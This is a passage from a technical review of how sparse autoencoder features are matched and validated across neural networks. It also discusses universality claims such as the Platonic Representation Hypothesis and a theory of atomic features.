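For other features, researchers can write their own texts. Ognev and colleagues searched for 13 kinds of concept, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. They accepted a feature only if it responded to the concept in all four models and the ordinary text that activated it most strongly also fit the concept. Most candidates failed, but one that passed responded to praise in both English and French, although the dictionary was trained on English text. A similar search in a newly attached model could show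 whether a feature seems missing only because there were too few examples of it.

Atlas A provides a direct check on the panel's influence in the Qwen case, because its panel included Qwen. If Atlas A contains the same political features with strong directions only in Qwen, they are probably a real peculiarity of Qwen within this group of models. If other panel models also use them, the residual in Atlas B came from the fit or the texts. Changing the panel can also reveal a fault shared by every model in the original panel. Such a fault becomes part of the reference, so it will not appear in the residual of a new model that has it.

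A difference that survives these checks should also recur when researchers train the dictionary again. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature in Qwen under all three seeds, at every share of the dictionary they tried reserving for each model. They found the American exceptionalism feature in Llama under only two of the three seeds when that share was 5 per cent, although Llama was the same each time.

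## Testing whether a match is real

Researchers can find a feature under every seed and still pair it with the wrong feature in another model. Most published match rates depend on similar directions or similar activations. Two features can agree on both and still represent different things, or represent the same thing and affect their models differently. The available tests, from weakest to strongest, are:

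| What has to agree | How researchers check it | False match it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine between the decoder directions | A feature whose best available partner is not close |
| Activation | Correlation between strengths on the same text | Similar directions that fire on different tokens |
| Label | Score a label from one model on the other model's activations | Features that fire together in one set of texts but represent different things |
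| Effect | Remove or strengthen each feature and compare how the output changes | Features with the same label that the models use differently |

### Directions can match when activations don't

Two features can share a decoder direction and still fire on different tokens, because the encoder sets when a feature fires and how strongly. *Beyond SAEs* measures directions and strengths separately on artificial data with known features. An ordinary ReLU SAE with about 6,000 features recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, but its strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.78. Most of the error came from the encoder, which estimates every strength in a single step. When Choi and colleagues kept the same dictionary and solved for the strengths separately for each activation, the correlation rose to 0.96.

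Comparing activations catches this kind of error, but the result depends on which texts are used. Suppose one feature responds to the word "bishop" in any sense and another only to the chess piece. They fire on the same tokens in chess commentary and look identical, but only the first fires on a history of the Church. If the first feature were labeled "chess piece", testing it on the history would show that the label is wrong.

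### Labels that carry over to other models

Ognev and colleagues tested labels on 100 of SharedSAE's 32,768 features, chosen to include common and rare ones. A language model wrote the labels from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, and the researchers scored them on separate text with FADE, a framework that gives four scores. Clarity measures whether the label is specific and unambiguous. Responsiveness measures whether the feature fires on what the label describes, and purity measures whether the label distinguishes the feature from unrelated activity. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the label suggests.

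They kept only labels with a clarity of at least 0.9. A "shared label" is one description written from all four models' combined activations.

| Labels | Share kept | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, each scored in its own model | 4–10% | 0.95–0.98 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.32–0.41 |
| Shared label, scored only in models where it is clear | 11% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
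| Shared label, clear in at least one model, scored in all four | 17% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Clearest label from any single model, scored in all four | 30% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

A clear label mostly stays clear in the other models. The last two rows slightly overstate this because their averages include the model in which the label qualified. Some of the drop from 0.98 to 0.85 was inevitable because the higher figure covers only cases selected for high clarity.

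The bigger problem is that few features have a clear label. Even with four attempts per feature, one from each model, 70 per cent of the sampled features had no label that reached 0.9 in the model it came from. Sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to be the cause, because labels for the separate SAEs reached 0.9 even less often. In an atlas that inherited labels at this rate, most entries would be blank or vaguely described.

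Another test by the same researchers gave a much better result. For each of 90 features, they wrote four labels, one from each model's examples, without seeing the other models' labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 features. Most of the 90 features responded to phrases or grammatical patterns, and 15 to abstract topics. However, the researchers had picked most of the candidates because many models used them and their strengths correlated well, so these features had already passed the activation test. This result applies to the best-matched part of the dictionary, and the 100-feature sample is a better guide to the rest.

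They also report that FADE scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity correlate between models at about 0.9, so a feature that is easy to describe in one model tends to be easy to describe in another. This correlation would hold even if some of the descriptions were wrong. The correlation was weaker, between 0.37 and 0.46, for faithfulness, the only one of the four scores that involves changing the model.

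### Removing a feature and then its match

The strongest test compares the effects of removing each feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, by Karl Li, does this for pairs of SAEs trained on the same vision model from different seeds. It uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, which split an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token.

To remove a feature, Li subtracts its contribution from every token at one layer and runs the remaining layers on what is left. Let $\delta$ be the resulting change in the model's output, and $\delta'$ the change from removing the matched feature instead. The output error is

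$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over all the tokens of all the test images. If the two changes are identical, the error is 0. If removing the match does nothing, it is 1, and if the changes are equally large but unrelated, it is about 2. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in exactly the right direction but only half as much just passes.

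Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li matched each feature one-to-one, by decoder cosine, with a feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. The table also includes the test that Paulo and Belrose used for shared features, which requires a cosine of about 0.7 or more for both the encoder and the decoder.

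| Setting | Features per SAE | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect when removed | Same effect in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

Every pair that passed the output test also had both cosines above 0.7, but many other pairs above that threshold failed it. At layer 6 of DINOv2, two in five of the pairs above the threshold failed, so an atlas based on cosines alone would count about 70 per cent too many matches there.

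The settings differ in too many ways to say why the pass rates vary so much. The SAEs for layer 6 had 552 features active on each token, while the smaller SAEs at layer 11 had 76. Researchers normally allow far fewer than 552 in language models. The exact bound affects the pass rate less than the setting does. With a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the pass rates for the two DINOv2 settings were 7.5 and 61 per cent, and with a bound of 0.5 they were 16 and 75 per cent.

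Almost none of the control pairs passed:

| Control | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Match in an SAE whose decoder directions stay random | 0 of 3,200 in every setting |
| Match in an SAE trained on random noise with the same covariance | 0 of 2,560 for SigLIP, 1 of 2,560 for DINOv2 layer 11 |
| Real SAEs, with the matches shuffled among features | 0 of 4,608 across the three settings |
| Copy of the same SAE, with the encoder rows shuffled | 0 of 640 |

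The copies with shuffled encoders show most clearly that matching directions are not enough to establish a real match. Every pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, yet none had the same effect, because the features fired on the wrong tokens. Li also ran a check that should succeed, reordering and rescaling an SAE's features without changing what they contribute, and all 640 pairs passed.

A feature might also fail because the other SAE has split it into several. To allow for this, Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features, fitted to reproduce the original contribution. This raised the number of passes in the third setting only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852. In each setting, at most 11 of the pairs that had failed the cosine test now passed. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures. They could still come from two SAEs dividing a plane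 in different ways, because a weighted sum with fixed weights can't convert one division into the other.

### Why a high cosine is not enough

Li also measures the same error at the layer where the feature is removed, which doesn't require running the rest of the model. On token $t$, let the feature have strength $a_t$ and direction $d$, and let its match have strength $b_t$ and direction $d'$. Both directions have length one. Removing the features subtracts $a_td$ and $b_td'$, so the layer error is

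$$\frac{\sum_t\lVert b_td'-a_td\rVert^2}{\sum_t a_t^2}
=\frac{\sum_t a_t^2+\sum_t b_t^2-2\,(d\cdot d')\sum_t a_tb_t}{\sum_t a_t^2}.$$

Now define

$$c=d\cdot d',\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t b_t^2}{\sum_t a_t^2}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sum_t a_tb_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $r$ compares how strongly the two features fire overall, and $\rho$ is the cosine between their lists of strengths, which is close to their correlation when both features are rare. Dividing each term by $\sum_t a_t^2$ gives

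$$\text{layer error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Suppose two features have nearly the same direction ($c=0.95$) and fire in similar patterns ($\rho=0.9$) with equal overall strength ($r=1$). The layer error depends on the product of $c$ and $\rho$, so small mismatches in direction and firing compound. Here the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.29, and the pair fails.

| Case | $c$ | $\rho$ | $r$ | Layer error | Within 0.25? |
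|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same direction, similar firing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.29 | No |
| Nearly the same direction, closer firing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Identical direction, half the tokens in common | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| Identical firing, direction at the usual threshold | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | No |

For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. A pair can therefore meet the bound only if $c\rho$ is at least √0.75, about 0.87. A match at the common threshold of 0.7 cannot meet it, even if the two features fire identically.

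This is a strict standard for current SAEs. The method in *Beyond SAEs* reached an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds on real models and an average correlation of 0.78 between strengths. A feature with those values would have a layer error of at least 0.57. Many features are above average and would do better, but the typical one would not pass.

With the same bound of 0.25, the layer error wrongly predicted the result of the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86, even with thresholds tuned on a separate setting. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it was still more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. It is also faster to compute, adding about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later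 layers.

A false match can still have a low layer error. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the gap between them persisted on a third set of images. The two changes to the output were almost the same size, so they must have pointed in different directions. Researchers could screen an atlas with the layer error and use the output test only for features someone intends to edit.

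Li also wanted to check whether features that pass keep the same label, using the objects that people had outlined in the images. This was impossible because more than nine in ten features didn't correspond to any labelled object. The few cases available suggest that a shared label is the easier test to pass, since 29 of the 30 failing pairs in which both features had a label had the same one.

### Comparing effects in different language models

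Li's test works because both SAEs belong to one model, so the two changes in the model's output are measured in the same coordinates. The outputs of two language models are harder to compare, especially when their tokenizers differ. Ognev and colleagues instead compared which words each feature makes more likely.

In one test, the decoder direction of each of 280 features was added in each model at four times the feature's typical strength, and the 30 tokens whose scores rose the most were listed. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher, because the test compared the tokens' spelling and not their meaning. For example, a feature for layers of rock made "sedimentary" more likely in Gemma but the equivalent Chinese words more likely in Qwen. Features for fragments of words produced incoherent lists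 in every model.

They also steered each model with 12 labelled features and had a language model judge the resulting texts without knowing which feature had been used. At a feature's natural strength, the share of texts containing its concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the writing stayed about as coherent. At twice that strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but the writing was clearly less coherent. Random features of the same size never changed the share by more than 4 points, so the effect comes from the feature's particular direction and not just from disturbing the model.

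Steering with the features for rock layers and for text in capital letters worked in all four models. Steering with those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had no effect at any strength. They may still be good matches, since a feature can help a model read a date without making it write one, but steering can't confirm this.

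Across a wider set of labelled features, Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature reflects the model's input and how well it controls the output. Between models, the input scores had a mean correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48, so a feature's score in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its score in another. They call this partial alignment. The evidence supports reusing SharedSAE's labels to find candidate features in another model, but not assuming that an edit that works in one model will work in the others.

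### A useless method with excellent scores

Brain researchers have already seen a registration method score well without registering anything. Rohlfing and Avants (2012) criticised a published method that had done well on standard measures of image similarity in *"Nonparametric Local Smoothing" is not image registration*. To show the flaw in these measures, they ran the same pairs of images through CURT, the Completely Useless Registration Tool.

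CURT sorts the pixels of both images by brightness. It then replaces the darkest pixel of the target with the darkest pixel of the other image, the second darkest with the second darkest, and so on. Suppose the target has four pixels with values (10, 200, 30, 90) and the other image has (80, 20, 190, 5). CURT returns (5, 190, 20, 80), which closely resembles the target. But CURT moves pixels without regard to what they show, so in a brain scan, a pixel from the front of the head could end up at the back.

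CURT beat the published method on every measure for every pair of images. On a picture of a bird, its output had a correlation of 0.999 with the target, compared with 0.987 for the published method. However, CURT guarantees that the final images look alike, and the measures covered only that similarity, not whether corresponding parts had ended up in the same place.

A similar trick would work on feature dictionaries. If someone sorted the features in two dictionaries by how often they fire and paired them by rank, the firing rates would agree almost perfectly, although the paired features might have nothing in common. This is why random pairs of equally common features scored nearly as well as real ones on Ognev and colleagues' measure of how evenly the models share a feature. Before trusting a match's score, researchers should check what score a method like CURT would get.

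### Shuffled matches

The simplest control keeps both dictionaries but shuffles which features are paired. The shuffle should swap only features that fire about equally often, because common features overlap more by chance. When Ognev and colleagues made 100 such shuffles, the typical correlation between partners fell to about zero, and the number of paired features that both models selected on a token fell to about 3 of 128. The real pairs did better than all 100 shuffles on every main measure.

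When researchers have searched for the best partner, the control has to include the search too. Shuffling alone is too easy a control, because the best of thousands of candidates will look good even if none is related. Ognev and colleagues ran a best-match search on the raw coordinates of the models' residual streams, without any SAEs, and got a median correlation of 0.14. That is a more reasonable baseline than zero for the 0.45 they found between separately trained SAEs, but it is rough, because the models have at most 2,048 coordinates each and the dictionaries have 32,768 features. Another strict control is to compare each feature with its second-best match, as Lim and colleagues did.

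### Random dictionaries

A dictionary can also score well when its directions have barely moved from their random starting points. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

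These constrained SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predict when features fire, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. This result counts less against SAEs than it seems to, because when a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, 36 per cent of its squared length can still be learned. When the researchers froze the directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Still, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

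Good reconstruction is also weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

SAEs trained from the same random start can falsely match if their directions stay near it. Suppose a direction in each of two such SAEs drifts until its cosine with the shared start is 0.8. If the drifts are unrelated, the two final directions will have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If each had stayed at 0.85 instead, their cosine would be about 0.72, enough to count as a match at the usual threshold although the SAEs learned nothing in common. Researchers can avoid this by giving every SAE a different random start.

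The output test is much better at detecting random dictionaries, since no pair with random directions passed it. But each of Li's random SAEs had its own initialization. Two frozen SAEs with the same initialization would have identical directions and might well pass.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Two dictionaries might also match because of the text, without either model having learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also used the models as they were before training.

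A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. For the largest model, labels for the random copies were about as accurate as those for the trained model, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. Accuracy fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

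An untrained transformer still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for single words even though the model has learned nothing about them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect from more abstract features, while in the random copies most features continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

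Two untrained models with the same tokenizer could therefore have many matching features for single words. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, single-token features also matched best. A study that makes claims about what models have learned should report the match rate for SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights, and count single-token features separately. Lan and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues both found much less agreement between models with random weights than between trained ones.

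### Held-out text

Any choice made from a sample, such as the rotation, the matching, the threshold or the labels, can overfit that sample, so researchers need to score these choices on separate data. Li used 4,000 images to train the SAEs, 500 to make predictions and another 500 to test those predictions. When Li repeated the test on 500 new images, the number of passing pairs hardly changed. Ognev and colleagues wrote their labels from a million text positions and scored them on 200,000 others.

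Testing on new text of the same kind reveals overfitting, but not whether a label is true only of that kind of text. For example, testing the "bishop" features on more chess commentary would not show whether their label holds in other kinds of text.

### A checklist for a published atlas

Someone deciding whether to trust an atlas could check whether its makers:

- list the models, layers, SAE settings and texts behind each recurrence rate
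- started every SAE from different random directions
- report match rates for shuffled pairs and for SAEs on untrained copies of the models, as well as for two seeds of the same model
- count the features they filtered out, and separate single-token features from the rest
- compare when matched features fire, as well as their directions
- scored each label in every model on new text, and say how many entries have no clear label
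- removed or strengthened a random sample of features in each model and compared the effects
- chose their thresholds before seeing the final results, or show how the results change with other thresholds

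## What a shared atlas would show about universality

If an atlas passed all these checks, people would probably cite it as proof that AI models learn universal features. That statement combines four claims, and an atlas could support some of them without supporting the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Models have similar geometry: they place the same inputs close together or far apart | Scores well above those for shuffled inputs, at a fine scale as well as a coarse one | A close fit on the texts used to find the map |
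| Models contain the same features | High recurrence rates across dictionaries that researchers trained separately for each model | Similar geometry, or one dictionary trained jointly |
| Models use those features in the same way | Similar changes in output when researchers remove or strengthen matched features | Similar labels or activations |
| Models agree because of the world they describe | Agreement that persists when the data, architecture and objective all change | Any number of models trained in much the same way |

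Similar geometry doesn't imply that models have the same features, because the axes of a common space are arbitrary. Lan and colleagues describe an intermediate claim, "analogous feature universality", which requires features to be arranged alike but not to be identical.

### The universality hypothesis of 2020

Olah and colleagues proposed universality in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on image-recognition networks, as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them, so their version covered both which features models contain and how models compute with them.

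"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" based its case for universality on a handful of simple features. It reported detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in four networks of different design. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The paper called this evidence anecdotal. It warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could correlate strongly and still differ in important ways. It called for research showing that the same weights connect the same features in several models.

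If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". The second outcome would also make a shared atlas pointless.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" because their data all come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things, with the shadows standing for training data.

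Their measure of geometry is mutual nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, it compares the $k$ inputs nearest to $i$ in model A with the $k$ nearest in model B:

$$s_i=\frac{\lvert \mathcal N_k^{A}(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^{B}(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

If the two lists of ten have two inputs in common, the score is 0.2. The final score is the average over all inputs.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They also compared image models with language models, using 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models matched the image models more closely, but the highest agreement score was only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise, or weak agreement.

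Comparing a model trained only on images with one trained only on text gives better evidence about the cause than comparing two language models, because the image and text models have no training documents in common.

They suggest three reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every kind of data records every event without loss. In this world, a contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, arrives at vectors whose dot products equal

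$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. It is log 4 for two events that occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Images and text record the same events, so the probabilities are the same in both, and the two learners end up with the same geometry. As an illustration, the researchers worked out an arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in images, and another from language. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

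Real data lose information, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", so Huh and colleagues expect agreement to stop at whatever the two kinds of data have in common. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a full table of these values would cover billions of items, and that vectors with a few thousand dimensions can reproduce it only if it has a very simple structure, for which they know of no evidence. They add that Huh and colleagues' argument applies to certain contrastive learners, and that it is unclear whether it extends to models that predict the next token.

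*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects Huh and colleagues' Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could reply that models converge to a representation of that distribution, but they would then have to specify which one.

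### Coarse agreement, fine disagreement

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models agree less than the original scores implied. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' main patterns of similarity among all the inputs. For unrelated models, its expected value grows roughly with width divided by the number of inputs, and some models in the comparison had widths eight times the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

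To correct for both problems, they shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They find the score $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, then rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With $\tau=0.4$, the correction changes a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

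In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the agreement on neighbours. In a set of 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours make up the nearest 1 per cent, and some may be only vaguely similar because the set contains nothing closer. They kept the same 1,024 queries, added millions of candidate neighbours, and compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

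| Candidates | Ten nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The harder test doesn't fully explain the low scores, because two image models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger sets. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of candidates instead of the ten nearest, agreement between images and text held steady at every size. Image and language models therefore agree on broad categories but much less on details. Given a photograph of a car, the image model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Some finer agreement remains, since even a score of 0.008 is thousands of times what chance would give.

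The researchers also checked whether newer language models continued the upward trend, using 55 models in all. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued. They kept the image model fixed, and improving the language and image models together might give a different result.

Longer captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, agreement between image and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. It reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between image models when measured by RSA, which compares all the distances, and 83 to 92 per cent when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the main patterns. By contrast, six language models from different families arranged captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to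 0.98.

That last result is encouraging for registering language models to one another, since their geometry is already very similar. But the similarity is much weaker between models trained on different kinds of data, so language models may be alike partly because they were trained on similar text.

### Sparse features can agree better than activations

None of these measures compares individual features. Bangachev and colleagues suspect that what models share is a list of attributes for each input, and they write a model's vector for input $x$ as

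$$f(x)=A\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big)+\eta(x).$$

The entries of $z(x)$ are 1 for attributes the input has and 0 for the rest, and they are the same in every model. Each model has its own weights $m(x)$ for the attributes, its own directions $A$ and its own error $\eta(x)$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, one model might give the dog a weight of 3 and the beach a weight of 1, and another might do the reverse. The attributes would be the same in both models, but the photograph's distance from other pictures of dogs would differ. This would explain why models share neighbours more than distances.

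They tested the idea on 30 sets of vectors from 24 image, text and image–text models. Using captioned photographs, they trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on each set, then tested whether models agreed more closely on nearest neighbours when these were based on feature strengths instead of the original vectors. Most pairs of models did, especially when one had processed images and the other text. The few exceptions were mostly pairs that had processed the same kind of data. One family of image models, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had looked very unlike the others, but most of this difference disappeared with sparse features.

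The researchers also paired the features one to one. The total similarity was thousands of standard deviations above what they got with shuffled photographs. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show how many features match well.

Sparsity may explain only part of the gain, because SAEs may also help by removing a few components that dominate a model's vectors. The comparison excluded features that were active on more than 10 per cent of inputs, and in a separate test, subtracting each model's mean vector also raised agreement. The comparison also used ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, which is the coarse scale that Koepke and colleagues criticise. It still supports using sparse features as the entries of an atlas.

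### When two good dictionaries must agree

A shared list of attributes is useful only if researchers can identify it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg ask when a second list could describe a model's vectors equally well.

They define a dictionary by its size $m$ and its description length $k$. It has $m$ directions of length one, the columns of a matrix $B$, and a rule $u$ that gives each input at most $k$ non-zero strengths, none of them negative. It must also satisfy

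$$\lVert Bv\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert\quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries,}$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Two different lists of $k$ strengths differ in at most $2k$ entries, so this condition prevents them from adding up to the same vector.

Now suppose that a model's vectors are exactly $f(x)=Az(x)$, where the dictionary has $M$ features and at most $K$ are active at once. Suppose also that the inputs are rich enough. Every set of $K$ features must occur together on some inputs, and their strengths must vary too much to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Then a rival dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must be the same list in a different order if it has

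- the same size and description length ($m=M$ and $k=K$), or
- a shorter description length ($k<K$), or
- fewer features and less than twice the description length ($m<M$ and $k<2K$).

The last two conditions contradict being the same list, so no such rival exists. For a true dictionary of 100,000 features with at most 50 active, the theorem gives:

| Rival's size | Most features active at once | Can it be exact? |
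|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | Only if it is the same list |
| Any | 49 | No |
| 90,000 | 99 | No |
| 90,000 | 100 | The theorem doesn't rule it out |
| 120,000 | 50 | The theorem doesn't rule it out |

The last row matters in practice because nobody knows $M$ for a real model, so a researcher could train a dictionary that is too large.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of a plane that two SAEs split into different sets of three directions. The three directions in each set add up to zero, so $Bv=0$ for $v=(1,1,1)$, which violates the condition on $B$. Uniqueness can fail when too many features share too few dimensions.

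Real SAEs are never exact, and they probably have too few features. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active features, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature always appears with another. The last assumption is hard to avoid, since *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. Under these and some technical conditions, the dictionary recovers every feature $i$ whose frequency satisfies

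$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where the features are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant.

Peng and colleagues explain the principle with an example from vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by coining one word for both. But describing a tree alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover more situations with the same number of words.

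The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, that is about 360, ignoring the constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

### How the predictions came out

The theory predicts that common features will still appear when the dictionary changes. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

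| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features in small SAEs reappear in all larger ones | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal components |
| Large SAEs contain both broad features and narrower versions of them | For prefixes, places and species, average recovery was highest at one of the two largest sizes |

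They also found a case where splitting reversed. A feature for the prefix "a" faded in medium-sized SAEs, which had separate features for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", but returned in the largest. It did not fade when the smaller SAEs had as many active features as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features.

These results fit the theory, but they could also arise if some topics are so common that almost any sparse method finds them. Both models give a single vector for a whole text, and Peng and colleagues say the residual stream still needs to be tested. The second test changed the texts used to train the SAE but kept the same embedding model, so it doesn't show whether models trained on different data would share features.

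The theorem also covers only one model at a time. Universality would require different models to have the same feature strengths $z(x)$ with different directions, a possibility that the researchers call "platonic atoms". Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 features (8 per cent) matched at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 (21 per cent) at 0.5. The matches include features for trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch. Large SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds also disagree, so some of the mismatch between models probably comes from the SAEs.

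### Is there a correct dictionary?

Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite lesson from the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds. They regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. If they are right, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong.

Some features may span several dimensions instead of lying along a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) allows for such features, whose values might form a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features trained on a circle spread their directions around it, with each SAE feature firing on one arc, and none of these numbers of features is the correct one. A larger SAE might also use its extra features to divide the circle more finely instead of learning rare features.

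Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curved shapes if they tend to be active together, and that small sets of features in their SAEs traced out dates and colours. This shows that curved shapes are compatible with a fixed list of features, but not that such a list exists.

If there is a correct list of features, dictionaries trained from different seeds should agree more as researchers add features and training data and choose the number of active features better. If there isn't, the dictionaries should keep differing. The evidence so far is mixed. Training dictionaries on GPT-2 for longer made more features stable but never eliminated the unstable ones. Larger dictionaries agree less between seeds, but that is also consistent with the atomic theory, since the extra features are rarer and the theory guarantees only the common ones. Most plausibly, many common features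 have one best description, while some crowded subspaces have many equally good ones.

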